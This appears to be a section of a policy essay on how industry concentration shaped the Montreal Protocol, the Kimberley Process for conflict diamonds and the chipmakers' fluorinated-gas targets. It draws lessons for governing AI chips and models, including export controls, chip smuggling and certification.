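The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes* reported at the time that the Protocol could take effect only once eleven countries, accounting for at least two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. A government that ratified early therefore did not have to make the cuts alone. This threshold was much like Schelling's k, the smallest coalition worth joining, but the negotiators measured it by the amount of the chemical as well as by the number of countries, so small users could not bring the treaty into force without the large ones. But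 countries that together used more than a third of the world's CFCs could block it, and the United States alone used nearly that much. By August 1988 the United States had ratified, but Japan and the European countries had not finished doing so. The treaty took effect on 1 January 1989.

Trade rules made it costly for countries to stay outside the Montreal Protocol. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of the treaty's taking effect. The treaty limited each member's consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports, but from 1993 members could no longer subtract exports to non-members, so those exports counted against the exporter's own limit. A producer gained little by moving to a country that had not joined, since it would lose most of its customers. These rules served the same purpose as the penalty in the earlier example of five companies.

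Developing countries had contributed little to ozone depletion, but their demand for CFCs was growing, and new factories there could have undone the cuts elsewhere. The treaty let those that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person delay their cuts by ten years. Many still objected because rich countries used more than 80 per cent of all CFCs and owned the technology to replace them. In London in 1990, governments set up a fund to help developing countries pay to replace CFCs. Rich countries also promised to make the technology easier to obtain, but they refused to require companies to license it, so DuPont and its rivals kept control of their substitutes.

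The delay did little damage in the first few years. Industrialised countries cut their consumption from 971,342 tonnes in 1986 to 636,588 tonnes in 1990, according to UNEP figures in the India Environment Portal's *Drop in consumption level of CFCs, halons* (1992). Consumption in developing countries rose by 39 per cent, but only from 18,791 to 26,193 tonnes. These figures leave out India and China, which had only recently joined and were the most able to build large industries of their own.

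In the United States, the regulations favoured companies already in the business. The EPA (1992) gave allowances to companies that had produced or imported CFCs in a baseline year and reduced them over time. A newcomer would have had to buy an allowance from one of these companies. For CFC-11, one of the two most common types, the Code of Federal Regulations lists baseline consumption allowances of 32,054 tonnes for DuPont, 22,684 for Allied-Signal, 21,740 for Elf Atochem's American arm, 12,696 for LaRoche and 1,673 for ICI's American arm. This barrier may not have mattered much to newcomers, since CFCs were being phased out. The market for substitutes was harder to enter, because making them took advanced chemical engineering and hundreds of millions of dollars. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that the large producers all gained from the treaty and that the small ones, especially in developing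 countries, were the main losers.

### Why DuPont changed sides

Maxwell and Briscoe emphasise the profit that DuPont expected from substitutes. CFCs had become a cheap commodity that earned little, whereas the company expected the new chemicals to sell for five to ten times as much, with fewer competitors. The refrigerant was such a small part of the price of a refrigerator that buyers would hardly notice the increase. But no producer could create this market alone, because customers would buy CFCs from another producer. The substitutes would be profitable only if a rule bound all the producers. This explains why DuPont asked for an international limit and not only an American one, which would have left its European rivals free to sell CFCs as they had after 1978.

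DuPont's spending on research is consistent with this explanation. Falkner reports that the company revived its work on substitutes in 1986, before the treaty, and spent over $30 million on it in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989. Producers could also profit from scarcity before CFCs were phased out. The EPA projected that the five American producers could earn about $7 billion from the treaty and the resulting shortages, and an analyst told The Christian Science Monitor that DuPont's profits from CFCs were already 50 per cent higher in 1987 than in 1986. Congress later taxed part of this windfall.

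DuPont changed its position in 1986, once regulation looked likely. The prospect of profit does not explain the change, because DuPont already knew by 1980, the year it helped to organise the opposition, that several substitutes existed and would cost more. The profit was also uncertain. DuPont had to give up on one promising solvent when it proved highly toxic to laboratory animals, and its main replacement for refrigerants still faced at least five years of safety tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. If that compound had failed, DuPont could have lost the new market to a competitor.

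*Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (Haas, 1992) offers a rival account, which credits an "epistemic community", an international network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials who shared an understanding of the problem. They collected evidence, took it to governments and manufacturers, and helped write the policies that followed. By influencing the United States and DuPont, they changed the circumstances in which other governments and companies had to decide. Joseph Glas, who ran DuPont's CFC division, also attributed the company's decisions to science, writing in *Du Pont's position on CFCs* that its position had evolved with the best available scientific information.

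This account fits March 1988 very well. DuPont reversed its position nine days after the Ozone Trends Panel reported, and McFarland had been the panel's only member from industry. The account fits the treaty less well. On the day governments signed it, a NASA aircraft flew into the ozone hole and measured a reactive form of chlorine at about 500 times its normal level while ozone plummeted, the trade weekly C&EN (1988) reported. Negotiators had therefore agreed on deep cuts before scientists obtained some of their strongest evidence that chlorine caused the hole. That link was also well established by the time Heckert told the senators that dramatic cuts were unnecessary. The panel's new finding was that ozone was disappearing over heavily populated areas.

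Companies also drew different conclusions from the same research. Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations, and most users of CFCs still thought in 1988 that a 50 per cent cut was enough. Falkner argues that DuPont could have taken the same view, since the panel's findings did not require any particular policy. He sees DuPont's decision to endorse a complete phase-out as political in its own right. The endorsement split the industry and made it easier for governments to tighten the rules.

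Maxwell and Briscoe think that DuPont made the real decision in 1986 and that its announcement in March 1988 only sped up the exit. Heckert's letter is hard to reconcile with this. If DuPont had already committed to leaving the business, the senators had given its chairman a good opportunity to take credit for it, and he declined. More likely, the company expected CFCs to disappear eventually but hoped to control the pace, until the panel's report made faster regulation almost certain.

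Falkner is mainly concerned with the years after 1987. He argues that companies had power because they decided which technologies to develop, and governments could not realistically ban CFCs faster than industry replaced them. But producers and users had different interests, which limited what the chemical companies could obtain:

- European aerosol makers could have switched to another of the chemical companies' products. Once a few firms began to advertise "ozone friendly" sprays, the rest moved to hydrocarbons, which were cheaper.
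- Electronics companies had insisted that they needed the solvent CFC-113. They then found other ways to clean circuit boards, or stopped needing to clean them, and world consumption fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992.
- Refrigerator and air-conditioner makers worked closely with their chemical suppliers and waited for them to provide a replacement. Their use of ozone-depleting chemicals rose from about 420,000 tonnes in 1985 to more than 480,000 in 1990.

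The treaty applied the same limits to all these uses of CFCs, so it cannot explain the difference in speed. Falkner's argument can, though it is less useful for explaining why DuPont changed its position in 1986.

Judging by the dates, science and the threat of American law best explain when DuPont acted, while expected profit best explains why it moved before its rivals and what it asked governments to do. Maxwell and Briscoe would accept much of this, since they call political pressure, scientific knowledge and economic incentives all necessary. But their account limits how far the case applies to AI. DuPont could sell a replacement at a higher price once governments restricted the old product, whereas a developer that has to test its models more thoroughly bears a cost and may have nothing new to sell.

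### Defending the substitutes

The producers were relying heavily on hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) to replace CFCs. HCFCs also contain chlorine but do much less damage to ozone, and the 1987 treaty did not restrict them. DuPont planned to use them to meet up to 40 per cent of the future demand for CFCs. When environmental groups proposed to ban many HCFCs, the company told Congress that the alternatives would not be ready in time. It also argued that even the possibility of regulation would discourage investment and keep customers on CFCs for longer. The second argument had some merit, because a manufacturer would hesitate to redesign its products around a chemical that might soon be illegal. Congress nevertheless set limits in 1990, including an eventual ban on HCFC-22, the most widely used HCFC.

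Governments' positions came to resemble their companies' product plans. DuPont and Elf Atochem (formerly Atochem) invested in both HCFCs and hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine but are powerful greenhouse gases. ICI moved more decisively into HFCs and urged the British government to favour them. In the early 1990s, most European governments wanted to end HCFCs early. The United States, which had demanded strict limits on CFCs a few years before, resisted, as did France.

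At the 1990 London meeting, governments agreed only on a voluntary aim of ending HCFC use by 2040, or by 2020 if possible. They adopted binding controls in Copenhagen two years later, but allowed some use until 2030 after lobbying by American chemical and air-conditioning companies. In 1995 a panel of technical experts found that developed countries could feasibly stop using HCFCs in 2015, but advised that this would cost too much because equipment already in use would last much longer. Industry experts sat on such panels. Falkner stresses that they could not simply impose their companies' interests, but their judgement of what was practical set the terms of the debate.

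Greenpeace, an outsider to the industry, showed that refrigerator manufacturers could use other chemicals. In 1992 it persuaded DKK Scharfenstein, a nearly bankrupt East German manufacturer, to build ten refrigerators that used hydrocarbons instead of CFCs, HCFCs or HFCs. The large German manufacturers attacked the idea but adopted it when customers liked it. By 1996 hydrocarbons had 90 per cent of the German market for household refrigerators. In the United States, safety regulations kept the technology out, and manufacturers had already committed to the chemical companies' products.

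### Methyl bromide

Methyl bromide is a pesticide gas that farmers inject into soil before planting strawberries or tomatoes. It also destroys ozone, and developed countries agreed to phase it out by 2005. But they could ask for a "critical use" exemption if they had no technically and economically feasible alternative and losing the chemical would significantly disrupt a market. The United States obtained exemptions for 2005 equal to more than a third of its 1991 consumption, largely for fruit and vegetable growers, and California's strawberry growers kept theirs until 2016.

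The sociologist Brian Gareau argues in *From Precaution to Profit* (2013) that governments had begun to treat protecting a particular group of producers as a good reason to delay. A few companies made most of the methyl bromide, as with CFCs, but this concentration did not guarantee a quick phase-out. The growers who used it feared that foreign competitors would undersell them, and no large chemical company stood to gain from a single replacement in the way DuPont had expected to gain from replacing CFCs. The United States took its growers' side, and this time it slowed the treaty down.

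### CFC-11 from eastern China

Developing countries had to end almost all production of CFCs by 2010. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that global emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year after 2012, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006. Old foam and refrigerators still leak the gas, but those leaks could not easily explain the increase, so somebody was probably making CFC-11 again.

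In 2019, Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the rise in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China. Emissions there were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly around Shandong and Hebei provinces. That was at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had also found Chinese foam manufacturers that admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. The offenders were small firms that could make or use an old chemical with little risk of discovery, rather than the few large companies whose support had made the treaty possible.

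National reports had missed the rise in CFC-11 emissions, and scientists found it only because the gas stays in the air, where anyone with the right instruments can measure it. An AI company that secretly trains a model leaves no comparable trace. China's government investigated and tightened enforcement. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to roughly their 2008–2012 average, and emissions from eastern China also returned to their earlier level. Researchers have not established the source of the increase that came from outside eastern China.

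## De Beers and the Kimberley Process on conflict diamonds

De Beers dominated the diamond market far more than DuPont ever dominated the market for CFCs. For much of the twentieth century, the South African company controlled up to 80 per cent of the market (Bieri 2009, *The Quest for Regulating the Global Diamond Trade*). In the late 1990s, campaigners accused De Beers and other dealers of buying stones from rebel armies, which used the money to fight civil wars in Africa. About four years later, governments, companies and campaign groups launched the Kimberley Process, a hybrid regime that certifies rough (uncut) diamonds at national borders. They agreed on it fairly quickly, partly because of De Beers's size, but changing it since then has been much harder.

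### A market that depended on sentiment

De Beers sold diamonds from its own mines and bought others from outside producers. Its Central Selling Organisation offered the stones to a short list of approved dealers at prices the company set, and held stones back when demand was weak. In the 1990s De Beers lost much of its market share to new mines in Russia, Australia and Canada. In 2000 it announced that it would stop managing the whole market and concentrate on promoting its own diamonds, but it still sold more than half of the world's rough stones. Thousands of small family businesses further along the supply chain traded and cut the stones.

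Sellers of engagement rings are unusually vulnerable to bad publicity. In *The Kimberley Process Certification Scheme*, Bone (2012), who was De Beers's director of international relations, writes that a diamond's emotional value is "only what the consumer believes it to be". He admits that the industry had learned how emotional messages could also turn people against its product.

The campaign began in December 1998, when Global Witness, a small London group, published *A Rough Trade*. UNITA, a rebel movement that controlled close to 70 per cent of Angola's diamond mines, was selling diamonds in breach of United Nations sanctions. Global Witness accused De Beers of trading in them, along with Belgium, where Antwerp is the centre of the diamond trade. It estimated that conflict diamonds made up about 15 per cent of the world's trade in rough diamonds. In January 2000, Partnership Africa Canada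 described how diamonds paid for the war in Sierra Leone, where the rebels were notorious for cutting off people's limbs and recruiting children. In March, a United Nations investigation, the Fowler Report, detailed how governments and companies had broken the Angolan sanctions (Ziegler and Barnard, 2024, in *The (Re-)Regulation of International Economic Relations*).

The campaigners told shoppers they had a right to know where diamonds came from. They did not call for a boycott, because it would have hurt peaceful producers such as Botswana and South Africa. Industry officials feared one anyway and told Bieri they were thinking of the successful campaign against fur.

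### From Kimberley to Interlaken

South Africa, Botswana and Namibia called the first meeting, in May 2000, in the South African mining town of Kimberley. Jewellers can't easily tell which country a diamond came from, so customers who wanted to avoid Angolan stones might have avoided all African ones. De Beers had mines in all three countries, so the company and the governments both wanted to prevent this.

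Britain, the United States and Belgium, all important in the trade, also attended the early talks. Only governments could pass the laws and run the customs checks a certificate would need. Campaigners had the evidence and could embarrass anyone who stalled. Alex Yearsley of Global Witness recalled that some governments tried to keep his group out of a meeting, while others threatened to stay away unless it came. The industry knew how diamonds moved from mine to shop, but it needed a body to negotiate for all its companies, so it created the World Diamond Council in July 2000. Ian Smillie, who represented Partnership Africa Canada, thought that uniting thousands of small businesses was barely a problem once a company the size of De Beers was willing to engage.

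By early 2001 the negotiators had settled most of the design, including what a certificate would contain. Formal talks opened in Windhoek, Namibia, that February and were supposed to finish in October, but governments took a year longer. After a meeting in Brussels in April 2001, the campaigners complained publicly about the delay. The same De Beers executive, in an earlier account that Bieri quotes, described companies and campaigners as "united in their frustration" with governments. Thirty-seven states and the European Commission launched the scheme at Interlaken, Switzerland, in November 2002, and certification began in January 2003.

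### How the scheme works

The scheme defines conflict diamonds as rough diamonds that rebel movements or their allies use to finance armed conflict against legitimate governments. The definition leaves out diamonds mined with forced labour or from a field where the government's own army has killed people.

A country that joins must write the scheme's minimum standards into its own law. If it mines diamonds, it must track each stone from the mine to the office that issues certificates. The government then seals the parcel in a tamper-proof container and attaches a forgery-resistant certificate describing the contents. Customs officers in the importing country check both. States join voluntarily, but the laws they adopt bind companies, and traders who evade the rules can face criminal charges.

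Participants may trade rough diamonds only with one another, much as the ozone treaty restricted trade with countries outside it. A diamond producer that stays out has almost nobody to sell to. The Indian Express' *What are ‘blood diamonds’ and why does the Kimberley Process matter?* (2026) reports that the scheme now has 60 participants representing 86 countries, because the European Union counts as one, and that by the scheme's own estimate it covers 99.8 per cent of the trade.

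The certificates cover diamonds only until they are cut. The World Diamond Council set up its own System of Warranties for polished stones and jewellery in 2002, under which sellers declare on their invoices that their diamonds come from legitimate sources. A jeweller's assurance to a shopper therefore rests on statements from a series of companies, with a government certificate only for the rough stone.

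Companies and campaign groups are observers in the Kimberley Process. They have considerable influence because they sit on most of the working groups that prepare decisions, but only governments decide, and they do so by consensus. A single objection can block a new rule or a country's suspension. For years the scheme also had no permanent staff, and the chair passed to a different country every year.

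The Kimberley Process had no formal monitoring at first. In October 2003 the participants added annual reports, voluntary review visits and compulsory missions for serious cases. A visiting team was meant to include three government officials, one person from the industry and one campaigner. The United Arab Emirates volunteered first, others followed, and by 2007 every participant except Venezuela had invited a team. Bieri takes this as evidence that the scheme had legitimacy, since nobody had to shame the slower countries into inviting a team. The example also resembles Finnemore and Sikkink's norm cascade, because countries conformed once enough others had.

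The visits varied in quality. In 2008 a nine-member team went to Guinea, where a 600 per cent rise in official diamond exports over two years suggested smuggling. The team spent less than two hours outside the capital and had not finished its report almost eleven months later. In 2009 Smillie, who had helped design the reviews, called them a disaster because governments often ignored the recommendations and nobody followed up.

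### Why the industry agreed so quickly

The political scientist Virginia Haufler attributes the speed of the negotiations largely to the industry's concentration. She also thinks it helped that two complementary sets of norms were emerging at the time, one about how companies should behave and the other about when outsiders should intervene in civil wars.

The dates support her on the industry, which had a single negotiating body two months after the first meeting, whereas governments missed their own deadline by a year. But De Beers also had little to lose. South Africa and Botswana get most of their diamonds from volcanic pipes, which companies mine with heavy machinery on sites they can guard. Namibia's diamonds are scattered along its coast, but companies mine them on an industrial scale too. All these stones are easy to certify. In Sierra Leone, Angola and the Democratic Republic of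 Congo, diamonds are scattered in riverbeds, where anyone with a shovel can dig for them. Certification was far more difficult there, and it shut out stones whose supply De Beers did not control. The company may even have gained from the rule, as a large firm can when a regulation raises its rivals' costs. So the case doesn't show that a dominant company would agree as readily to a norm that was expensive for it.

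Kantz, in *The Power of Socialization*, focuses more on how the industry and the other parties influenced one another. In her account, companies absorbed new ideas about their responsibilities during the talks and also taught others their own view of the problem. Bieri gives some idea of how this happened, describing a dozen side meetings and the industry's many receptions and cocktail parties. Within months, campaigners were on first-name terms with De Beers officials they had recently been accusing. But Kantz argues that this mutual persuasion could not have begun without power. Some of that power was structural, coming from a party's position in the economy, and some was discursive, coming from the ability to shape how people understood the issue.

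This order of events is plausible. De Beers began negotiating after campaigners had shown they could damage its product, and the friendly relations developed afterwards. This might also explain why those relations mattered less once the threat had faded. Bieri doubted in 2009 that campaigners could repeat their success, because a government's failure to meet technical standards makes a much duller story than a rebel army selling blood diamonds.

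In De Beers's own account, Bone is frank about the company's interest in the scheme. He calls it the industry's "primary safeguard" because it protects legitimate traders from criminals and reassures customers. He blames its failures on governments that don't enforce their own laws, an explanation that suits a company executive but fits much of the evidence. He also asks for a permanent secretariat, more openness, wording on human rights, and majority voting on many decisions, which is more than a company content with a weak scheme would need. He writes that requiring consensus tempts governments to hold up simple decisions while they bargain over unrelated ones.

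Haufler doubts that the model would work for other "conflict commodities", because the diamond market is so unusual. She sees border controls as the scheme's main potential strength, but says weak governments were undermining them. The International Peace Information Service (IPIS), a Belgian research institute, is harsher, arguing in *Why the Kimberley Process is not the answer* that certification conceals more problems than it solves.

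### Fewer conflict diamonds

Ahmed Bin Sulayem, who chaired the scheme for the United Arab Emirates, defends it by pointing to its results. In *Indispensable integrity*, he writes that conflict diamonds made up an estimated 4 to 15 per cent of the market before the scheme began and now make up less than 1 per cent. He argues that critics fault the scheme for not solving problems it was never meant to address.

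The fall in the percentage of conflict diamonds is probably real, but the scheme can't explain all of it. The wars in Angola and Sierra Leone both ended in 2002, before any country had issued a certificate under the scheme. Earlier sanctions and publicity may have helped to end them, and certification may have made it harder for new rebel groups to sell diamonds, but the figures can't separate these effects. The figures also count only diamonds that fund rebels, so the percentage does not change if soldiers seize a diamond field for their government and kill the people digging there.

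The scheme has acted firmly in some cases that fit its purpose. Its participants expelled the Republic of Congo in 2004 and readmitted it three years later. In 2013, after a rebel coalition called the Seleka overthrew the government of the Central African Republic, the participants banned the country's diamond exports. They lifted the ban only in 2024, as IPIS's *Kimberley Process lifts conflict diamonds embargo on the Central African Republic* explains.

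The participants were more lenient with Venezuela. Partnership Africa Canada reported in 2006 that smugglers were taking large quantities of diamonds out of the country. A review team confirmed two years later that Venezuela was breaking the rules, but the participants let it stay in the Kimberley Process after it promised to stop exporting. In May 2009 Partnership Africa Canada found that miners were still digging and that the stones were going to Brazil and Guyana, both participants.

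### When a government is responsible for the violence

Campaigners say Zimbabwe's army killed around 200 miners in the Marange diamond fields in October 2008. A Kimberley Process review mission visited in mid-2009 and recommended suspending Zimbabwe. Many governments and industry leaders agreed, but suspension needed every member's consent, and several countries, including South Africa and Russia, were reluctant.

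That November the participants agreed on a plan to supervise Marange's exports instead of suspending Zimbabwe. Two years later they allowed mines in Marange to export again. Global Witness left the Kimberley Process in December 2011, complaining that it had failed to deal with Zimbabwe, Venezuela and Côte d'Ivoire. Partnership Africa Canada, by then called IMPACT, followed in 2017. The two groups whose reports had started the campaign no longer lent the scheme their credibility or checked its work from inside. A coalition of mostly African groups stayed on as the civil-society observer.

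Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 raised the same difficulty on a larger scale. Russia produces about a third of the world's rough diamonds, and the state owns a large share of Alrosa, its main mining company. Its diamonds can help pay for a war, but they do not meet the definition of conflict diamonds because the army fighting the war belongs to a recognised government. The European Union holds that money from rough diamonds must never fund conflicts of any kind, according to *Kimberley Process* (2025), a statement from its diplomatic service, the EEAS. Russia participates in the Kimberley Process, so it can block any decision against itself. The G7 countries and the European Union eventually banned Russian diamonds through their own sanctions.

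### Trying to change the definition

The World Diamond Council has for years asked governments to widen the definition of conflict diamonds. A three-year effort ended without agreement in New Delhi in November 2019, the trade publication Rapaport reported. Shamiso Mtisi, who coordinated the civil-society coalition, complained that governments had got lost in discussing rules and procedures, according to IPIS's *Conflict diamond certification scheme unable and unwilling to reform* (2019). In 2022 the council's president told delegates in Botswana that failure was "not an option", but they again failed to reach agreement.

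Hopes rose in May 2025, when the African Diamond Producers Association, which represents fifteen member countries, proposed its own text. Its definition would cover armed groups and others under United Nations sanctions (Singla, *Kimberley Process Moves Closer to Redefining ‘Conflict Diamonds’*, 2025). By the November meeting in Dubai, the draft also covered forced and child labour and serious human rights abuses (Jewellery Monthly, *Kimberley Process Urged to Adopt Expanded Definition of Conflict Diamonds*, 2025).

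Accounts of the draft differ on whether it covered violence by governments. Jewellery Monthly's summary included violence by "State or private actors", but IDEX Online's *Sunk* reported that the African producers' text did not cover violence by a state's armed forces. Jaff Bamenjo, the civil-society coordinator, told IDEX that the only dispute was whether to include armed forces. Western governments and his coalition wanted to include them, while African producers, Russia and its allies did not. Many of the African governments argued that including them would politicise the scheme and undermine their sovereignty. Five days of talks ended without agreement.

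The Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition's *No remedy for a broken Kimberley Process* (2025) called this a "massive disappointment", though not an unexpected one. JCK's *Kimberley Process Meeting Ends With “Everybody Frustrated”* (2025) reported that the participants also failed to choose a chair for 2026. According to Bin Sulayem's *Why Nations Must Break the Deadlock Over Kimberley Process Leadership* (2025), they had also failed to agree on a chair for 2025, although three countries had offered, and the United Arab Emirates stayed on as caretaker.

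The alliance between companies and campaigners had also weakened. They had complained together about governments in 2001, but in 2025 the industry backed the African producers' draft while the campaigners opposed it as too narrow. Feriel Zerouki, then president of the World Diamond Council, accused potential objectors of setting impossible conditions "under the guise of doing the right thing".

India took the chair for 2026. That November, its ambassador to the United Nations, Parvathaneni Harish, argued that rules on natural resources work best when they are voluntary and based on consensus, according to News India Times' *India champions Diamond Trade and fairer rules at UN* (2026). Twelve days later, the participants met in New Delhi. The World Diamond Council's new president, Ronnie VanderLinden, told them they needed a decision on the definition, not "another review and reform cycle",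 according to IDEX Online's *WDC Chief*.

India's commerce ministry announced four decisions on 5 December 2026, all of them administrative: the secretariat's funding for 2027–2029, its 2027 budget, the procedure when there is no vice-chair, and the choice of Armenia to chair the Kimberley Process in 2028. The ministry did not mention a new definition of conflict diamonds. India had wanted a communiqué that everyone agreed on, but the outcomes appeared in a statement by the chair, as Asianet Newsable's *Kimberley Process Plenary Meeting Concludes with Key Institutional Decisions* (2026) reported.

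### What De Beers's consent is worth now

In 2000 De Beers could bring most of the industry with it. It now sells perhaps a third of the world's rough diamonds, and Alrosa is a rival of similar size. De Beers's support for a stricter rule would not bind Alrosa, whose home government can veto the rule. Even the whole industry's support did not produce an agreement in 2025, because companies have no vote. De Beers had the most influence while everyone was still deciding whether to create the scheme, because governments held the power to change it once it existed.

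Laboratory-grown diamonds have further reduced the company's influence. Factories, mainly in China and India, make stones that jewellers can tell from mined ones only with instruments, and sell them for a fraction of the price. De Beers began selling laboratory-grown jewellery under the Lightbox brand in 2018, but decided in 2025 to close the business. The Kimberley Process does not certify these stones, and VanderLinden asked the New Delhi meeting to agree on wording that would distinguish them from mined diamonds.

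Customers who worry about conflict diamonds can now buy laboratory-grown ones. This should make miners keener to have a credible scheme, because doubts about mined diamonds help their competitors. But it also means that an agreement among all the mining companies covers less of what jewellers sell. The trade in rough diamonds fell from $77.8 billion in 2008 to $50.9 billion in 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *India Strengthens Global Trade While Hosting Kimberley Process Event*, though laboratory-grown stones are not the only cause. Cutting and polishing is now the most concentrated part of the industry, and more than 90 per cent of it takes place in India, so a rule that India enforced on its workshops would probably affect more stones than a promise from De Beers.

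### Could a similar scheme work for AI?

Nobody appears to have published a detailed plan to copy the Kimberley Process for AI models or chips. The closest proposal is probably *International Governance of Civilian AI*, which draws on the international bodies that set standards for aviation, shipping and preventing money laundering. It would create an International AI Organization to certify countries, rather than individual companies, that meet international oversight standards. Other countries could then ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries.

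Like the Kimberley Process, this plan relies on national law and on trade barriers against outsiders. Under Kimberley, each government certifies its own exports, but under this plan an international body would certify each government. Judging by Marange, the voting rule would matter a great deal, because if withdrawing a certificate required unanimous consent, the United States and China could each protect their own developers.

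Like diamonds, AI chips are physical goods that cross borders, so a certificate could travel with them. Chip production is much more concentrated than diamond mining ever was, and has no equivalent of the thousands of people who dig up diamonds with shovels. According to If Anyone Builds It's *Article VI*, part of a draft treaty on AI, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors that go into them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes a type of machine essential to producing these processors.

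But chips are easy to smuggle. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that, unlike nuclear material, they give off no radiation for border guards to detect. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had taken the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips to China by the end of 2025, in breach of American export controls. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power for AI. The Kimberley Process relies on customs officers at both ends of a shipment, so a similar scheme for chips could not stop this smuggling unless the importing country also wanted to stop it.

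Models are much less like diamonds. A rebel who sells a diamond no longer has it, but anyone with a model's parameters can copy them quickly and retrain the copy to remove its safeguards. *Governing the Hardware Substrate*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives this as a reason to regulate chips instead. The largest models take up terabytes, which may make theft somewhat easier to notice. But many customers never receive a copy. They send their questions to a developer's computers over the internet, so there is no shipment for customs to inspect.

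A Kimberley certificate also records where a diamond came from, which is all a buyer needs to know to judge whether it helped fund a war. The danger of an AI model depends on what it can do and who is using it, so its certificate would have to cover tests and safeguards, and might be out of date after the next modification. It would also be harder to threaten AI companies with a loss of customers, as happened to De Beers before it joined the Kimberley Process. A diamond loses most of its purpose if its owner is ashamed of it, but a model that writes good software is just as useful to a customer who disapproves of the company that made it.

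## Chipmakers' agreement to cut fluorinated gases

Chipmakers use fluorinated gases to etch circuits into silicon wafers and to clean the chambers of their machines. *Modelling China's Semiconductor Industry Fluorinated Compound Emissions* (Bartos, Kshetry and Burton, 2007) reports that between 10 and 80 per cent of the gas may pass through the machines into the air. The industry calls these gases perfluorocompounds (PFCs), a group that includes perfluorocarbons and a few related gases such as nitrogen trifluoride. The EPA puts their average warming effect over a century at 10,000 times that of carbon dioxide, and they can stay in the atmosphere for thousands of years.

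In 1999 the main chipmaking industries set themselves a worldwide target for cutting these emissions, which the EPA calls the first climate goal for a whole global sector. No treaty required the target. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 covered most of the gases, but its limits applied to countries, and each government decided what to require of its chip factories.

### How a trade body came to set a climate target

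The World Semiconductor Council, whose members are national and regional industry associations, set the target. Masayo Wakabayashi's Japanese study, *半導体産業によるPFC排出削減の自主的取り組み* ("The semiconductor industry's voluntary efforts to cut PFC emissions"), traces the Council to a trade dispute. A chip agreement between the United States and Japan was due to expire in July 1996, and the Japanese industry proposed that associations from several countries take over some of its functions. Japan's trade ministry seems to have steered this proposal. The American, Japanese, European and Korean associations had founded the Council by April 1997, and Taiwan's joined in 1999. Antitrust lawyers attend the meetings because the delegates' companies compete with one another.

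The chipmakers acted without a treaty, but governments had already started work on PFCs and gave them considerable encouragement. In 1996 the EPA and the American industry formed a partnership in which companies agreed to take cost-effective measures, estimate their emissions every year, have a third party verify the estimates and report them to the agency. American and Japanese officials began meeting about the gases that year, and 25 Japanese companies announced their own plans in 1997. In 1998 the two governments agreed that the main chip-producing countries should have a common goal. The EPA's *Basic Information* describes the American partnership as a catalyst for similar programmes in Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan. The agency had an interest in saying so, but the dates support the claim.

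### The 1999 target and the reported result

In April 1999 the Council announced that its members would reduce their emissions to at least 10 per cent below the 1995 level by the end of 2010. The EPA's *International Activities* explains that Korean and Taiwanese manufacturers used negligible amounts of PFCs in 1995, so Korea measured its cut from 1997 and Taiwan from the average of 1997 and 1999. According to slides in the EPA's *PFC Emission Reduction Partnership for the Semiconductor Industry* (2002), the target applied to each association and not to individual companies. A company could therefore make only small cuts if others in its country made larger ones.

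According to the EPA, the Council's member companies account for more than 90 per cent of the world's chip production. Wakabayashi gives a similar figure for production capacity but includes China, which had no target before 2011, so the first target probably covered a somewhat smaller share.

The World Semiconductor Council (2018) puts the final reduction at 32 per cent, more than three times the target. Worldwide chip sales had doubled, from $144 billion in 1995 to $298 billion in 2010. American emissions fell by 31 per cent, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Global Semiconductor Industry Exceeds Goal to Reduce Greenhouse Gases* (2011). Wakabayashi gives reductions of 41 per cent for Europe and 50.6 per cent for Japan. If all these figures are right, Korean and Taiwanese emissions together must have fallen by less than 32 per cent, or risen.

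The Council measured its older members' cuts from a year of fairly low emissions, which made the target harder to meet than a high-emission baseline would have. American emissions peaked in 1999, and by 2000 Japan's were 73 per cent above their 1995 level, so Japan had to cut them by almost half from that level to reach the target. Korea and Taiwan got easier terms, because their later baselines included emissions from processes that their manufacturers had adopted after 1995.

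It is harder to know what would have happened without the agreement. In the late 1990s the industry expected emissions to reach seven or eight times their 1995 level by 2010 if nobody acted. But this was the industry's own forecast, and companies would probably have made some cuts anyway to save on gas. Wakabayashi concludes that the effect of the companies' measures can't be isolated in most regions, because the published figures leave out how much gas the factories used.

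Japan's chipmakers bought more gas in 2010 than in 1995 but emitted half as much, mostly because they had installed equipment that breaks the gas down before it leaves the factory. This equipment removed 1.9 per cent of the PFCs in exhaust gases in 1995 and 74.5 per cent in 2010. Some of the improvement came from closing old production lines during a slump and moving production abroad. If a factory moved to a country outside the agreement, the Council's emissions total fell even if global emissions did not.

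The Council also relied on its members' own data, and it publishes only combined figures, so outsiders can't tell which companies did well. In the years after 2010, one region found that it had submitted wrong numbers. The Council had already published a slight rise in its emission rate, but the corrected data showed a fall of 7.1 per cent since 2010, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *GAMS Outcomes*. The error made the industry look worse, so it hardly suggests dishonesty, but the Council didn't notice it before publishing. American figures deserve more confidence, because large factories there must now by law report their emissions to the EPA.

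### From total emissions to emissions per wafer

By 2007 the founding associations had said they intended to keep their total emissions at or below the 2010 level until 2020. In May 2011 they agreed instead that members would use the best available practices in new factories. The Council expected this to bring emissions down to 0.22 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent per square centimetre of wafer by 2020, 30 per cent below the 2010 rate. Wakabayashi stresses that this figure was an expectation, not a promise. The agreement set no common rule for existing factories.

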